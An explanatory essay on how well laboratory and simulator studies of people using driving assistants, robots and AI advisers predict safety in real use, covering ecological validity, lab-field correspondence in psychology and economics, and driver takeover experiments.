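# How well laboratory studies of people using robots, driving assistants and AI advisers predict safety in real use

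## What does it mean for a study to be ecologically valid?

Suppose a carmaker announces that drivers can safely supervise its new steering assistant. The evidence is a study in which forty volunteers each spent an hour in a driving simulator, and all of them took over the steering when the assistant stopped detecting the lane markings. The car then goes on sale, and its owners use the assistant to commute for years.

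Many claims about the safety of automated systems in daily use rest on studies in which people drive with an assistant, meet a robot or judge a set of medical cases with advice from an AI program, often for about an hour. Such claims need ecological validity, which usually means how far a study's people, task, setting and duration represent the conditions to which someone applies the result. The term has a complicated history, and two people who say that a study "lacks ecological validity" may mean quite different things.

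### Brunswik's cues and the "real world"

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a much narrower meaning that did not involve laboratories. According to *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the property of the world that the cue helps a creature to judge. For example, suppose a green dashboard icon is meant to light up when a driving assistant detects the lane. The icon's ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, is the correlation across all trips between the icon being lit and the assistant actually detecting the lane. At a correlation of 1 the icon would be a perfect guide to whether the assistant detects the lane, and at 0 it would be useless for judging this.

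Brunswik had a separate idea, representative design, for the problem of generalising from experiments. Psychologists sampled people carefully because they wanted to generalise to people, but they took no such care in sampling situations. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, called this a double standard and illustrated it with research on how well people judge one another's character. Researchers would gather as many as several hundred judges but too often gave them only one person to judge. Such a study may support a conclusion about judges in general, but not about the people they judge, because it includes only one of them.

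The simulator study has the same fault, because it tested forty drivers on only one stretch of road with one kind of failure. A researcher who followed Brunswik would first describe the whole population of situations (say, every time in a year that the assistant loses the lane), then draw a sample from it and test the drivers in those situations.

Hammond reports two objections from experimental psychologists. The first was that nobody can sample situations. Hammond expected this objection to fade as recordings made it easy to replay situations such as a weather forecaster's radar screen. The second was that an experiment exists to test a hypothesis under chosen conditions and need not generalise beyond them. That is a fair defence of much basic research, but it doesn't help the carmaker, because the carmaker is making a claim about the road.

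The looser modern sense appears in a footnote to *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, in which the psychiatrist and psychologist Martin Orne (1962) described ecological validity as "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations" and credited that meaning to Brunswik. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, attributes the new sense to Orne and defends both uses, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. For example, suppose the dashboard icon goes dark before every failure in the simulator but often stays green on real roads. The volunteers then learn to trust a cue that is reliable only in the laboratory, so their prompt reactions are a poor guide to what owners will do.

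Hammond was less forgiving and called the "real world" an absurd concept. Holleman and colleagues also complain that researchers who appeal to the real world seldom state its properties, and that they rank studies from artificial to natural and from simple to complex without explaining what would count as natural, or complex for whom. A similar dispute arose at the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch. A critic, Professor Mills, objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had pointed to no concrete defect in the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the context and write about attention while baking a cake or attention in a waiting room, rather than "real-world attention".

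Engineers also use the term "ecological validity" vaguely. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, examined 118 publications from the engineering association IEEE that had the phrase in the title or abstract. In 37% of them it never appeared in the body of the text, and another 31% used it without defining it. In driving research, Araújo, Davids and Passos (2007), in *Ecological Validity, Representative Design, and Correspondence*, objected when three colleagues used the term to mean how well a simulator reproduces driving on the road. The entry in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, is more accepting of changes in the term's meaning, but it also warns against using the term to tick a box in one's own work or to attack other people's.

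"Ecologically valid" is a usable description as long as whoever uses it says what the study is valid for. For the carmaker, the answer is fairly definite: owners making their own journeys, over years, with whatever software the car has that day. Pinson and colleagues would drop the term altogether, which seems more than the problem requires.

### Four kinds of validity in one study

Suppose the carmaker also wants to know whether a buzzer helps. When the assistant loses the lane, twenty of the volunteers hear a buzzer and the other twenty see only the icon. The buzzer group takes the wheel sooner.

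Internal validity concerns whether the buzzer caused the difference between the groups. If the experimenter tested the buzzer group in the morning and the icon group after lunch, drowsiness could explain the result equally well.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A carmaker might measure "readiness to drive" by how long a driver takes to touch the wheel, but a driver can touch the wheel before looking up at the road.

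External validity is whether an effect holds for other people, places, times and versions of the system. It is a property of the results, and the direct way to establish it is to look for the effect elsewhere. Ecological validity is a property of the design, which a critic can examine before the study begins. A study can have either one without the other. A buzzer tested in a crude desktop simulation might work just as well on the road, because people everywhere react to sudden noise, while the results of a very lifelike study in one town might not hold in the next.

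Pinson and colleagues argue that realism does not guarantee validity, and they distinguish two kinds of realism. Mundane realism is the experiment's outward similarity to everyday conditions, such as a real car seat and a convincing windscreen. Psychological realism is similarity in the state of mind that the task produces. A simulator with poor graphics may be very good at producing boredom, which could matter more than the graphics in a study of supervision. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, as Holleman and colleagues relate, similarly asked whether the environment participants experience has the properties the investigator supposes it to have.

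### Six ways in which a study can differ from deployment

Thorndike asked critics for concrete defects, and it is reasonable to ask the same of anyone who criticises a user study. In studies of automated systems, most of the defects that matter concern the people, the task, the stakes, the duration, the failure rate or the version of the system tested.

Study participants may be students, employees of the manufacturer, or people who answered an advertisement. Owners chose and paid for the product, and some are older, more tired or more enthusiastic than any of the participants.

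Volunteers in a simulator only have to supervise the driving assistant, while drivers on their commute may also be distracted by a phone, a child in the back seat or thoughts about work. Drivers also choose when to switch on the assistant in their own car, which the experimenter usually decides in a study.

People may be more or less careful in a study than in real use. They may take less care because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a doctor who reads test cases cannot harm a patient. But they may take more care because a researcher is watching and they gain nothing by looking away. In real use, a commuter who answers a message while driving saves a little time on every trip and almost never faces any consequences.

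An hour is long enough to learn the controls. It is too short for habits that take weeks to form.

A laboratory study may have to make failures much more common than they are in real use. If a driving assistant loses the lane without warning once in 500 hours, forty volunteers driving for an hour each would encounter an average of 0.08 failures in total (40/500). To observe how every volunteer responds, the experimenter has to stage a failure for each of them, which makes the rate in the study 500 times the rate on the road. People tend to miss a larger share of rare things than of common things when searching for them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, so the study may well underestimate the share of failures that drivers would miss on the road.

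Last, manufacturers alter driving software and AI models after release, sometimes every few weeks, so a study may describe a version that nobody uses a few months later. An update that removes most failures also changes how closely users watch for the remaining ones.

### What drivers should do and what people do

For cars, the task depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). For studies of attention, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3.

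At Level 2, partial automation, the car both steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which sets out SAE's table of roles, the driver supervises the system, steps in as necessary, and takes over all of the driving immediately whenever the situation requires it. The car may not warn the driver. The carmaker's steering assistant is Level 2 if it also controls speed.

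At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all the driving while it is on, within the conditions it was designed for. The person in the driving seat need not watch the road but must be ready to resume driving promptly when the system issues a "request to intervene". According to SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A return to manual control is called a takeover at either level, with or without a request. SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. Regulators approved the first global technical regulation for such systems in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

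SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the role that the design assigns to the driver, which may differ from what the driver actually does. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Researchers have several terms for what people do in practice.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, so that failures go unnoticed. The failure rate matters because someone who looks away briefly from a very reliable machine may be dividing attention sensibly, even if they miss a failure.

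Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's advice, or on the absence of any, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A radiologist shows it by accepting a wrong diagnosis from an AI program, or by skipping part of a scan because the program marked nothing there. Reliance is the broader term for acting on a system's output, and it is appropriate when people follow correct output and reject wrong output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

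A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because a system is new to the user and that fades with exposure. It can make people more or less cautious, since a new owner may watch the assistant nervously or show it off to friends.

Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act in response to a safety or convenience feature, and it can reduce or cancel the feature's benefit. A driver who trusts a driving assistant to keep the car in its lane might set out on a long journey at night instead of waiting until morning.

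"Demand characteristics" is Orne's term for all the cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter hopes to find, including campus rumours, the recruiting advertisement and the procedure itself. These cues come from the study rather than from the machine. Orne thought that most volunteers want to be a "good subject" and act, largely without conscious intent, to support the hypothesis as they understand it. In an informal demonstration, acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour were told to do five push-ups and typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?". A volunteer in a simulator with a camera pointed at their face can easily guess that the researchers are interested in watchfulness. Orne held that no experiment can be free of such cues and recommended studying their effect, for example by asking participants afterwards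 what they thought the experiment was for.

### From the laboratory task to crash records

Study designs range from tightly controlled to uncontrolled. As a design gets closer to ordinary use, researchers are less able to decide what happens and to tell why it happened.

| Design | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task: people watch displays or judge cases on a screen | Precise control, many repetitions, low cost | Most of the surrounding activity, and all danger |
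| Driving simulator | The same emergency for every driver, without injury | Real motion and real risk |
| Test track | A real car with real forces | Ordinary traffic, and much of the surprise |
| Wizard-of-Oz study: a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is automatic | Reactions to machines that do not exist yet | The machine's own pattern of errors |
| Field trial: recruited people use a system, often on loan, in daily life while instruments record it | Weeks or months of use on the person's own errands | Control over events, and participants who chose the product themselves |
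| Naturalistic study: continuous recording of ordinary use, with no set tasks | Habits, including bad ones | Random assignment, and enough crashes to count unless the study is very large |
| Incident data: crash reports and investigations | Actual harm, including failures that nobody thought to stage | The uneventful trips |

How closely a simulator must match real driving depends on the question being studied. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the road, and relative validity if it gives only the same direction or order of effects. A carmaker choosing between a buzzer and an icon may need only relative validity, but one deciding how many seconds of warning to give needs absolute validity.

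In Wizard-of-Oz studies, the hidden operator is usually a competent person, so participants meet a robot that understands mumbled speech or a car that brakes carefully. They may have good reason to trust that simulated machine far more than they should trust the product that follows.

People in a field trial still know they are being recorded in daily life, at least at first, and a borrowed car is new to them. A longer trial reduces both problems, which is one reason to prefer several months to several days.

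Incident data come from real use, so there is little doubt that they resemble it. However, they lack a denominator, the total number of failures or amount of use from which the incidents came. An investigator can often reconstruct what a driver did in the last seconds before a crash, but the file contains nothing about drivers who met the same failure and corrected it. A hundred crashes with the driving assistant switched on would be alarming after a million kilometres of use and might be reassuring after ten billion, but crash reports alone do not include the total distance driven.

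## How often do laboratory findings match field findings?

Psychologists have studied many topics both in the laboratory and outside it, so researchers can check how well the results agree. This work mostly concerns subjects such as aggression, leadership and memory, and very little of it involves automated systems. It still gives a rough idea of how far to trust a laboratory result before considering a particular machine.

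### The record in psychology

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, collected 38 pairs of effects from 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Each pair consisted of the average effect in laboratory studies and the average effect in field studies of the same topic. They measured effect size as d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. For example, people behave more aggressively when they are anonymous, and d for this effect was 0.57 in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field.

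Across the 38 pairs, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that laboratory research in psychology had found "truth, not triviality". But social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, was about half as large in the field (0.25, against 0.47 in the laboratory). In six of the 38 pairs, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, ingratiating behaviour, such as flattery, earned people better evaluations in university studies (0.38) but very slightly worse ones elsewhere (−0.07).

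Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was 0.64, or 0.71 without one extreme pair, which the table leaves out. Mitchell expressed effects as correlations and counted those up to 0.20 as small and those above 0.40 as large.

| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign in the field |
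|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organisational psychology (the study of people at work) | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

Studies from the psychology of work raise the overall correlation considerably. Mitchell found that it drops to 0.55 without them. Some of the sign changes are probably unimportant, since an effect close to zero can easily change sign by chance. But about one in four results in social psychology reversed, which is still worrying for anyone who plans to act on a result tested only in the laboratory.

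Studies of people supervising machines look more like work psychology than social psychology. This is mildly encouraging, because laboratory findings in work psychology closely matched field findings. However, none of Mitchell's subfields covers these studies, and Mitchell could only guess at the reason for the close match. One suggestion was that work psychologists have traditionally distrusted laboratory studies, so authors and journal editors pay more attention to whether a result will carry over to the field.

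### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves open

A correlation measures how closely the order and relative spacing of effects in the laboratory match those in the field. Suppose three warning sounds shorten drivers' reaction times by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds in a simulator, and by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds on the road. The correlation is 1, but a carmaker relying on the simulator's figures would expect twice the benefit that drivers get on the road.

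Mitchell therefore also looked at the gap between the laboratory and field effects in each pair. The average gap was 0.01, so laboratory studies did not exaggerate effects overall. But the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.18, while the average effect in both settings was 0.17, so the laboratory result for any single topic could easily differ from the field result by as much as the average effect.

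*Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) reproduces a passage in which the textbook authors Myers and Twenge cite Mitchell for the statement that field effects have "mirrored" laboratory effects in many areas, especially when the laboratory effects were large. The statement is fair but incomplete, because the passage omits the cases in which the field effect went in the opposite direction from the laboratory effect.

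The pairs are also a selected set, because a topic gets a meta-analysis only after many people have studied it. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, those are usually topics on which the experiments have worked. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) use invented numbers to show how much selection can matter. In their example, lab and field results have a correlation of 0.14 across eight pairs of experiments, but 0.76 if the researcher fails to report two of the pairs.

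Coppock and Green also reviewed experiments from economics and political science. They started with about 80 papers and kept 12 cases in which researchers had explicitly paired a laboratory experiment with a field experiment. Across the 21 pairs of effects from these cases, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the effects, was 0.73. One of the 12 cases was by Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), who had complained that earlier comparisons, including Mitchell's, mixed studies with different timing, materials or participants. They ran their own laboratory and field experiments on newspapers at the same time, with people from the same population. Coppock and Green used only one of that study's 17 pairs of effects because they thought using all of them would give the study too much weight. With all 17 included, the rank correlation fell to 0.56.

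Researchers measured the outcome immediately after the treatment in all 12 laboratory experiments and nine of the field experiments. The agreement between them is some evidence that effects carry over from the laboratory to the field, but hardly any evidence about long-term use, such as whether the effects last six months.

Some laboratory results do not recur in other laboratories, so a mismatch with the field is not always due to the artificial setting. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, reports that when researchers repeated a large set of psychology experiments, fewer than 40% again gave significant results, and the effects were roughly half as large. In a similar exercise in economics, about two-thirds of the experiments replicated. List also describes a project in which Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of online participants to different experimental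 designs, all meant to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error. A carmaker that commissioned the same simulator study from two teams might well get noticeably different answers.

### Experiments that show what can happen

Some experimenters would reply that they never meant their results to apply outside the laboratory. The psychologist Douglas Mook made this case in his 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity*, whose central passage Anderson and colleagues quote. Mook listed four situations in which an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable. An experimenter may be asking whether something can happen, rather than whether it usually does. A theory may predict what ought to happen in the laboratory. An effect may seem more powerful if it appears even under unnatural conditions that ought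 to prevent it. Or the experimenter may want conditions that don't exist anywhere else.

Anderson and colleagues describe a 1968 experiment that tested a general principle, that memory works better when the surroundings at recall match those at learning. Some participants studied lists of words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights, and they remembered the words best when they put their heads back in the box. Memory inside such boxes has no practical importance, but other researchers later found the same effect in scuba divers who learned words underwater.

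Mook's argument works well for experiments that reveal a hazard. Suppose one volunteer in the carmaker's simulator is looking at the road, with both hands free, and does nothing as the car drifts out of its lane. That is enough to refute the claim that a driver who is looking at the road will always react. The researchers would have to rule out a fault in the simulator, but not show that the volunteer was a typical driver.

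A small laboratory study is poor evidence that something is safe, because a safety claim is usually about a rate. In the carmaker's simulator study, all forty volunteers took over when the assistant lost the lane. If drivers in general missed 7% of such failures, a group of forty would have about a one in twenty chance of missing none (0.93^40 ≈ 0.055). Even if the simulator were a perfect copy of the road, the study could not rule out a miss rate of several per cent, which would be alarming in a car that thousands of people drive every day.

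### Levitt and List against Camerer

Economists had a sharper version of this dispute. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, were mainly concerned with games in which people share money or return favours. In their model, a person chooses the action a that gives the highest utility:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

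W is the effect of the action on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes, v. M is the moral benefit or burden of the action, which depends on v as well as on social norms, n, and how closely others scrutinise the action, s. More scrutiny increases the burden of doing something that others disapprove of, so people should behave better in a laboratory than when nobody is looking.

Levitt and List drew on List's experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When a dealer thought the buyer could not have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, a higher offer brought hardly any improvement in quality.

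Another team studied the "dictator game", in which one person decides how much of a sum to give someone else. Under normal conditions, 46% of people gave away at least $3 out of $10, but only 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that two other groups collected data that cast doubt on this result.

The evidence on stakes is mixed. In one study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20% of the total, while another study found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. Who agrees to take part may also matter. Some card dealers declined to join the laboratory experiment, and List later observed them at the show without their knowledge. They treated buyers less generously than the dealers who had agreed to join, although the estimate was imprecise.

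If the model is right, scrutiny should affect behavior most when people know what they ought to do but would rather do something else. A volunteer on camera may ignore a phone they would pick up on the way to work. Scrutiny probably has much less effect on how quickly the volunteer reacts to a loud buzzer.

The economist Colin Camerer replied in 2010. According to Kessler and Vesterlund's summary in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015), he thought that these factors matter less than Levitt and List had suggested, and that experimenters can change most of them to imitate a particular setting. Camerer also distinguished a "policy view", that an experiment should help to forecast what will happen somewhere, from a "science view", that it should uncover general principles and need not forecast anything.

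Camerer examined six close comparisons of laboratory and field, and concluded that there was "no replicated evidence" that laboratory data in economics fail to generalise to the central features of field data. But Coppock and Green point out that the standard for a match varied from an effect with the same sign in one case to a similar coefficient in another and only a modest correlation in a third. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered that nobody could draw strong conclusions until researchers had run more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest. That seems right, and it applies as much to confident claims that laboratory findings don't generalise as to Camerer's conclusion. The two sides are closer on safety claims than they sound, because Camerer agreed that external validity is crucial under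 the policy view, which covers such claims.

Kessler and Vesterlund think that much of the argument was about the size of effects, although most experimenters claim to predict only the direction. In their framework, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), Y is an outcome and the Xs are all of its causes. For example, Y could be the time a driver takes to grasp the wheel and X₁ the loudness of a buzzer, with fatigue and traffic among the other causes. The direction of the buzzer's effect carries over from the laboratory to the road only if a louder buzzer consistently shortens the time and the other causes don't reverse this. The size carries over only if the buzzer's effect is the same however tired the driver is, and each increase in loudness has the same effect as the last. The conditions for size are much stronger, but Mitchell's reversals show that even the conditions for direction sometimes fail, especially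 when effects are small.

List's 2026 paper is a defence of laboratory experiments by one of their best-known critics. It divides the gap between a laboratory effect and the effect in ordinary life into four parts:

τ_lab − τ° = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

Here τ° is the effect on the people of interest, in their usual surroundings, when they do not know anyone is studying them. The four terms are the differences due to studying other people (S), using an artificial environment (E), participants' awareness of the study (A) and their decision to take part (P). A field trial with owners in their own cars removes S and E, but A and P remain because the owners know about the trial and agreed to join it. The terms can also have opposite signs. If a camera makes volunteers more careful and the absence of danger makes them less careful, a simulator study might produce the right estimate by luck.

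List argues that laboratory and field experiments complement each other, because the laboratory gives much firmer control over the conditions needed to identify a cause. Even with all four terms removed, a retailer who learns how customers in Atlanta behave in 2026 still has to argue that the finding applies to Phoenix in 2030, and a carmaker has to do the same for the next version of its software.

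### Possibility, direction, size and frequency

A study may be meant to show that an effect is possible, that it has a certain direction, that it has a certain size, or that something happens with a certain frequency. Each of these claims requires more of the study than the one before.

One clear case is enough to show that a driver can look at the road and still fail to react, provided that the laboratory itself did not cause the failure.

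"A buzzer makes drivers take over sooner" is a claim about the direction of an effect. To support it, researchers need a fair comparison between drivers with and without the buzzer, and some reason to believe that ordinary use doesn't reverse the effect. Months of false alarms might reverse it if they teach drivers to ignore the sound.

For a claim about size, such as "the buzzer saves 0.8 seconds", to hold on the road, anything that changes the saving must be about as common and as strong in the study as it is in real driving. This includes tiredness, distraction and long familiarity with the car. For simulators, this added requirement is the difference between relative and absolute validity.

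Most assurances of safety amount to a claim about frequency, such as "drivers miss fewer than one failure in a thousand." Supporting such a claim requires a large, representative sample of both drivers and failures. To be 95% confident of that figure, a carmaker would have to see drivers catch about 3,000 failures in a row. If the driving assistant loses the lane once in 500 hours, and failures have to be as rare in the study as in real use, that would take 1.5 million hours of driving.

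## Do people take over from a car in a simulator as they do on the road?

Most research on how drivers take back control of an automated car comes from driving simulators. How far the results apply to the road depends on which behaviour the researchers measure.

### Absolute and relative validity in numbers

Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, asked drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The simulator would have absolute validity for this task if drivers on a real motorway took about the same times. It would have only relative validity if they took, say, 3 and 4 seconds, because reading would still slow them but a carmaker who relied on the simulator would get both times wrong. It would have neither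 if reading made no difference on the road.

Simulators often reproduce the direction of an effect seen on the road but not its size, which is called relative validity. In *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler tested a smartphone app that assists drivers at traffic lights. Drivers who used it spent less of the journey speeding in both settings, but the reduction was smaller on the road.

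*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that directly compared a simulator with a real car on the road, using measures such as average speed, lane position and number of driving errors. The simulator had absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third. Wynne and colleagues found no simple relationship between how lifelike a simulator was and how valid its results were, so a carmaker can't assume that an expensive, lifelike simulator gives valid results.

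A simulator can also reproduce average driving behaviour without showing which people drive well on the road. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, had thirty people drive for about half an hour each in a full-size car surrounded by projected scenery, in a desktop simulator with three screens, and on real roads with a professional driving assessor in the car. People who did well in one simulator tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of 0.63. But the correlation between simulator performance and the number of faults on the road was only 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-size one. Eleven of the thirty made at least one error on the road dangerous enough to fail the Irish driving test.

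Part of the mismatch probably comes from the measures. The simulators recorded reaction times, speed and steering, while the assessor counted faults such as poor use of mirrors. With only thirty drivers, a measured correlation of 0.11 is also compatible with a true one as high as 0.45. Still, these simulator scores are not a sound basis for deciding who is a safe driver. Groeger and Murphy also found that skill at one manoeuvre was mostly unrelated to skill at another, even within the same simulator. Good agreement between simulator and road on speed is therefore little reason to expect the same for takeovers, which need their own comparison.

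### The standard takeover experiment

The usual design goes back to a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, according to de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*. Two papers from Delft University of Technology, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), describe recent versions. A typical experiment runs as follows:

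1. The researchers explain what the automated car can and cannot do. The participant takes a practice drive and learns a distracting task, such as the "n-back" task, in which people follow a series of items and report whether each one matches the item n places earlier.
2. The simulated car drives itself along a motorway at, say, 100 km/h while the participant does the task.
3. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car issues a takeover request. In one of the Delft experiments this is three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen.
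4. There is an obstacle in the lane ahead. The time between the request and the moment the car would hit the obstacle is the "time budget", which is most often 5 to 7 seconds.
5. The participant brakes, steers or presses a button to switch off the automation, then changes lane to avoid the obstacle.
6. The researchers calculate the takeover time, from the request to the driver's action. Many also record where the driver looked, when the hands reached the wheel and how violently the car swerved or braked.

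The participant then rests, fills in a questionnaire and does it again, nine times in one of the Delft experiments.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator with the cockpit of a production car inside a wrap-around screen, and says that the recordings ground its model in "real-world behavior". That description is too generous, because the driving was simulated. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that its participants may have reacted faster than drivers who rarely need to intervene, because they knew they would have to take over, and that crashing in the simulator had no real consequences for them.

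### The case against the standard experiment

De Winter and colleagues, who had run takeover experiments themselves, came to doubt such experiments. They drew on a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 129 studies, 96% of them in simulators. Among the studies for which they could find a driving time, the median was 36 minutes, including practice, which gives people little chance to become drowsy.

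In the meta-analysis, 93% of the takeover times came from participants who had received a request to take over. Real failures often come without one. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 occasions on which the human or the system switched off the automation in self-driving test cars in the United States. The human initiated three-quarters of them. This figure probably overstates how often the automation fails without issuing a request, because trained safety drivers may step in at the slightest doubt, even when the car would have coped. But Tesla's Autopilot has been involved in crashes in which it failed to detect the hazard and so issued no request.

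An experiment that measures takeover time from an alarm is a reasonable model of a Level 3 car that works as intended, but it cannot show how long the driver of a Level 2 car would need to notice a failure that triggers no alarm.

The time budget of 7 seconds is also odd. A car at 120 km/h covers 233 metres in that time, so its sensors would have to recognise an obstacle reliably at that distance. De Winter and colleagues doubt that they can, and ask why a car with such capable sensors would hand a potentially lethal situation to a distracted human when it could brake. They are not reassured by average takeover times of 1 to 4 seconds, because a few people take much longer and some of them would crash.

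They suspect that researchers favor time budgets of 5 to 7 seconds because these produce convenient data. With less time, some participants crash and leave gaps in the results. With more time, participants respond whenever it suits them, and the differences between experimental conditions become harder to see.

Some reviewers and colleagues objected that takeover studies measure far more than reaction time. De Winter and colleagues replied that Gold and colleagues had already measured gaze, hand movements and steering quality in 2013, and that many of these measures depend on one another, since a driver who takes over late has less time left to steer smoothly. Others pointed out that researchers have tried many warning designs and traffic conditions. De Winter and colleagues replied that most of these variations keep the same surprise alarm and the same few seconds to take over. Some takeover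 researchers work with carmakers, but de Winter and colleagues thought these researchers tended to keep the academic design instead of studying situations that the carmakers' cars had encountered in field tests.

Another objection was that cars will issue takeover requests more often as the technology improves. De Winter and colleagues answered that drivers cannot rely on requests unless the car never fails to issue one when needed, and that a car with this ability could just as well do all the driving. This argument works for obstacles but less well for planned limits. A car's map may show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, but the car may still be unable to drive through the town beyond. The paper allows for such cases and suggests time budgets of 20 seconds or more. Only a handful of the 129 studies used budgets above 15 seconds.

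A few takeover studies have kept people driving for 1.5 to 3 hours. The participants became tired but could still take over quickly, partly because they had learned from repeated requests what to expect. De Winter and colleagues concluded that research on crashes caused by fatigue may need a different method, such as naturalistic driving studies.

De Winter and colleagues had argued that many takeover findings, such as the effect of distraction on reaction time, were available decades ago from studies of braking in ordinary cars. Critics objected that results depend on context, so findings from manual driving do not apply to automated driving. Their most effective reply was that, if so, researchers should be using real automated cars instead of simulators. Cost and danger are good reasons to use simulators, but they don't make the results more applicable to the road.

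### Takeovers in real cars

Eriksson repeated the simulator experiment on two English motorways, with twelve different drivers in a Tesla Model S. An experimenter in the back seat sent a request to take over or hand back control every 30 to 45 seconds, and the drivers were to respond only when they felt it was safe.

Two Swedish experiments used Wizard-of-Oz cars with a second steering wheel and pedals hidden in the back. For *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (2024), Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten filmed the eyes of thirty Volvo employees on public roads in Gothenburg. For *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (2022), Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza staged an emergency on a test track, because on a public road this would have been unethical. After half an hour, the car ahead changed lanes and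 revealed a stationary, car-shaped balloon.

| Measure | Simulator | Real car | Who made the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to take over, with no deadline | 4.56 s | 3.08 s | Eriksson |
| Share of time looking at the road ahead in manual driving | 74.5% | 75.4% | Pipkorn and colleagues |
| The same share while the automation drives | 54% | 41% | Pipkorn and colleagues |
| Extra delay before steering round an obstacle, compared with drivers who had not been using full automation | 0.86 to 1.47 s | 0.28 s (test track) | Pipkorn and colleagues |

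Eriksson's drivers took over about 1.5 seconds faster on the road, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. Real danger may have made them quicker. But the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen, while the road drivers, in a Tesla, could press the brake, turn the wheel or push a lever beside it. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and more experience with driver assistance. Eriksson thought the setting explained most of the difference, because other researchers had found gaps of similar size for other tasks inside the car. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

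Eriksson also claimed strong evidence of relative validity from a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator and road times, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. The two groups were different people, so Eriksson sorted each group's times from shortest to longest and correlated the sorted lists. Two sorted lists nearly always have a high correlation, even if their contents are unrelated, because both rise from beginning to end.

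A proper test of relative validity compares the same effect in both settings, such as the delay caused by reading, but the road trial had no reading condition. The published medians allow one comparison. In the simulator, drivers were slightly quicker to hand control to the car (4.20 seconds) than to take it back (4.56 seconds). On the road, they were slightly slower to hand it over (3.18 seconds) than to take it back (3.08 seconds). The differences are small and the controls were not the same, so these results don't prove a reversal, but they don't support the claim of relative validity either.

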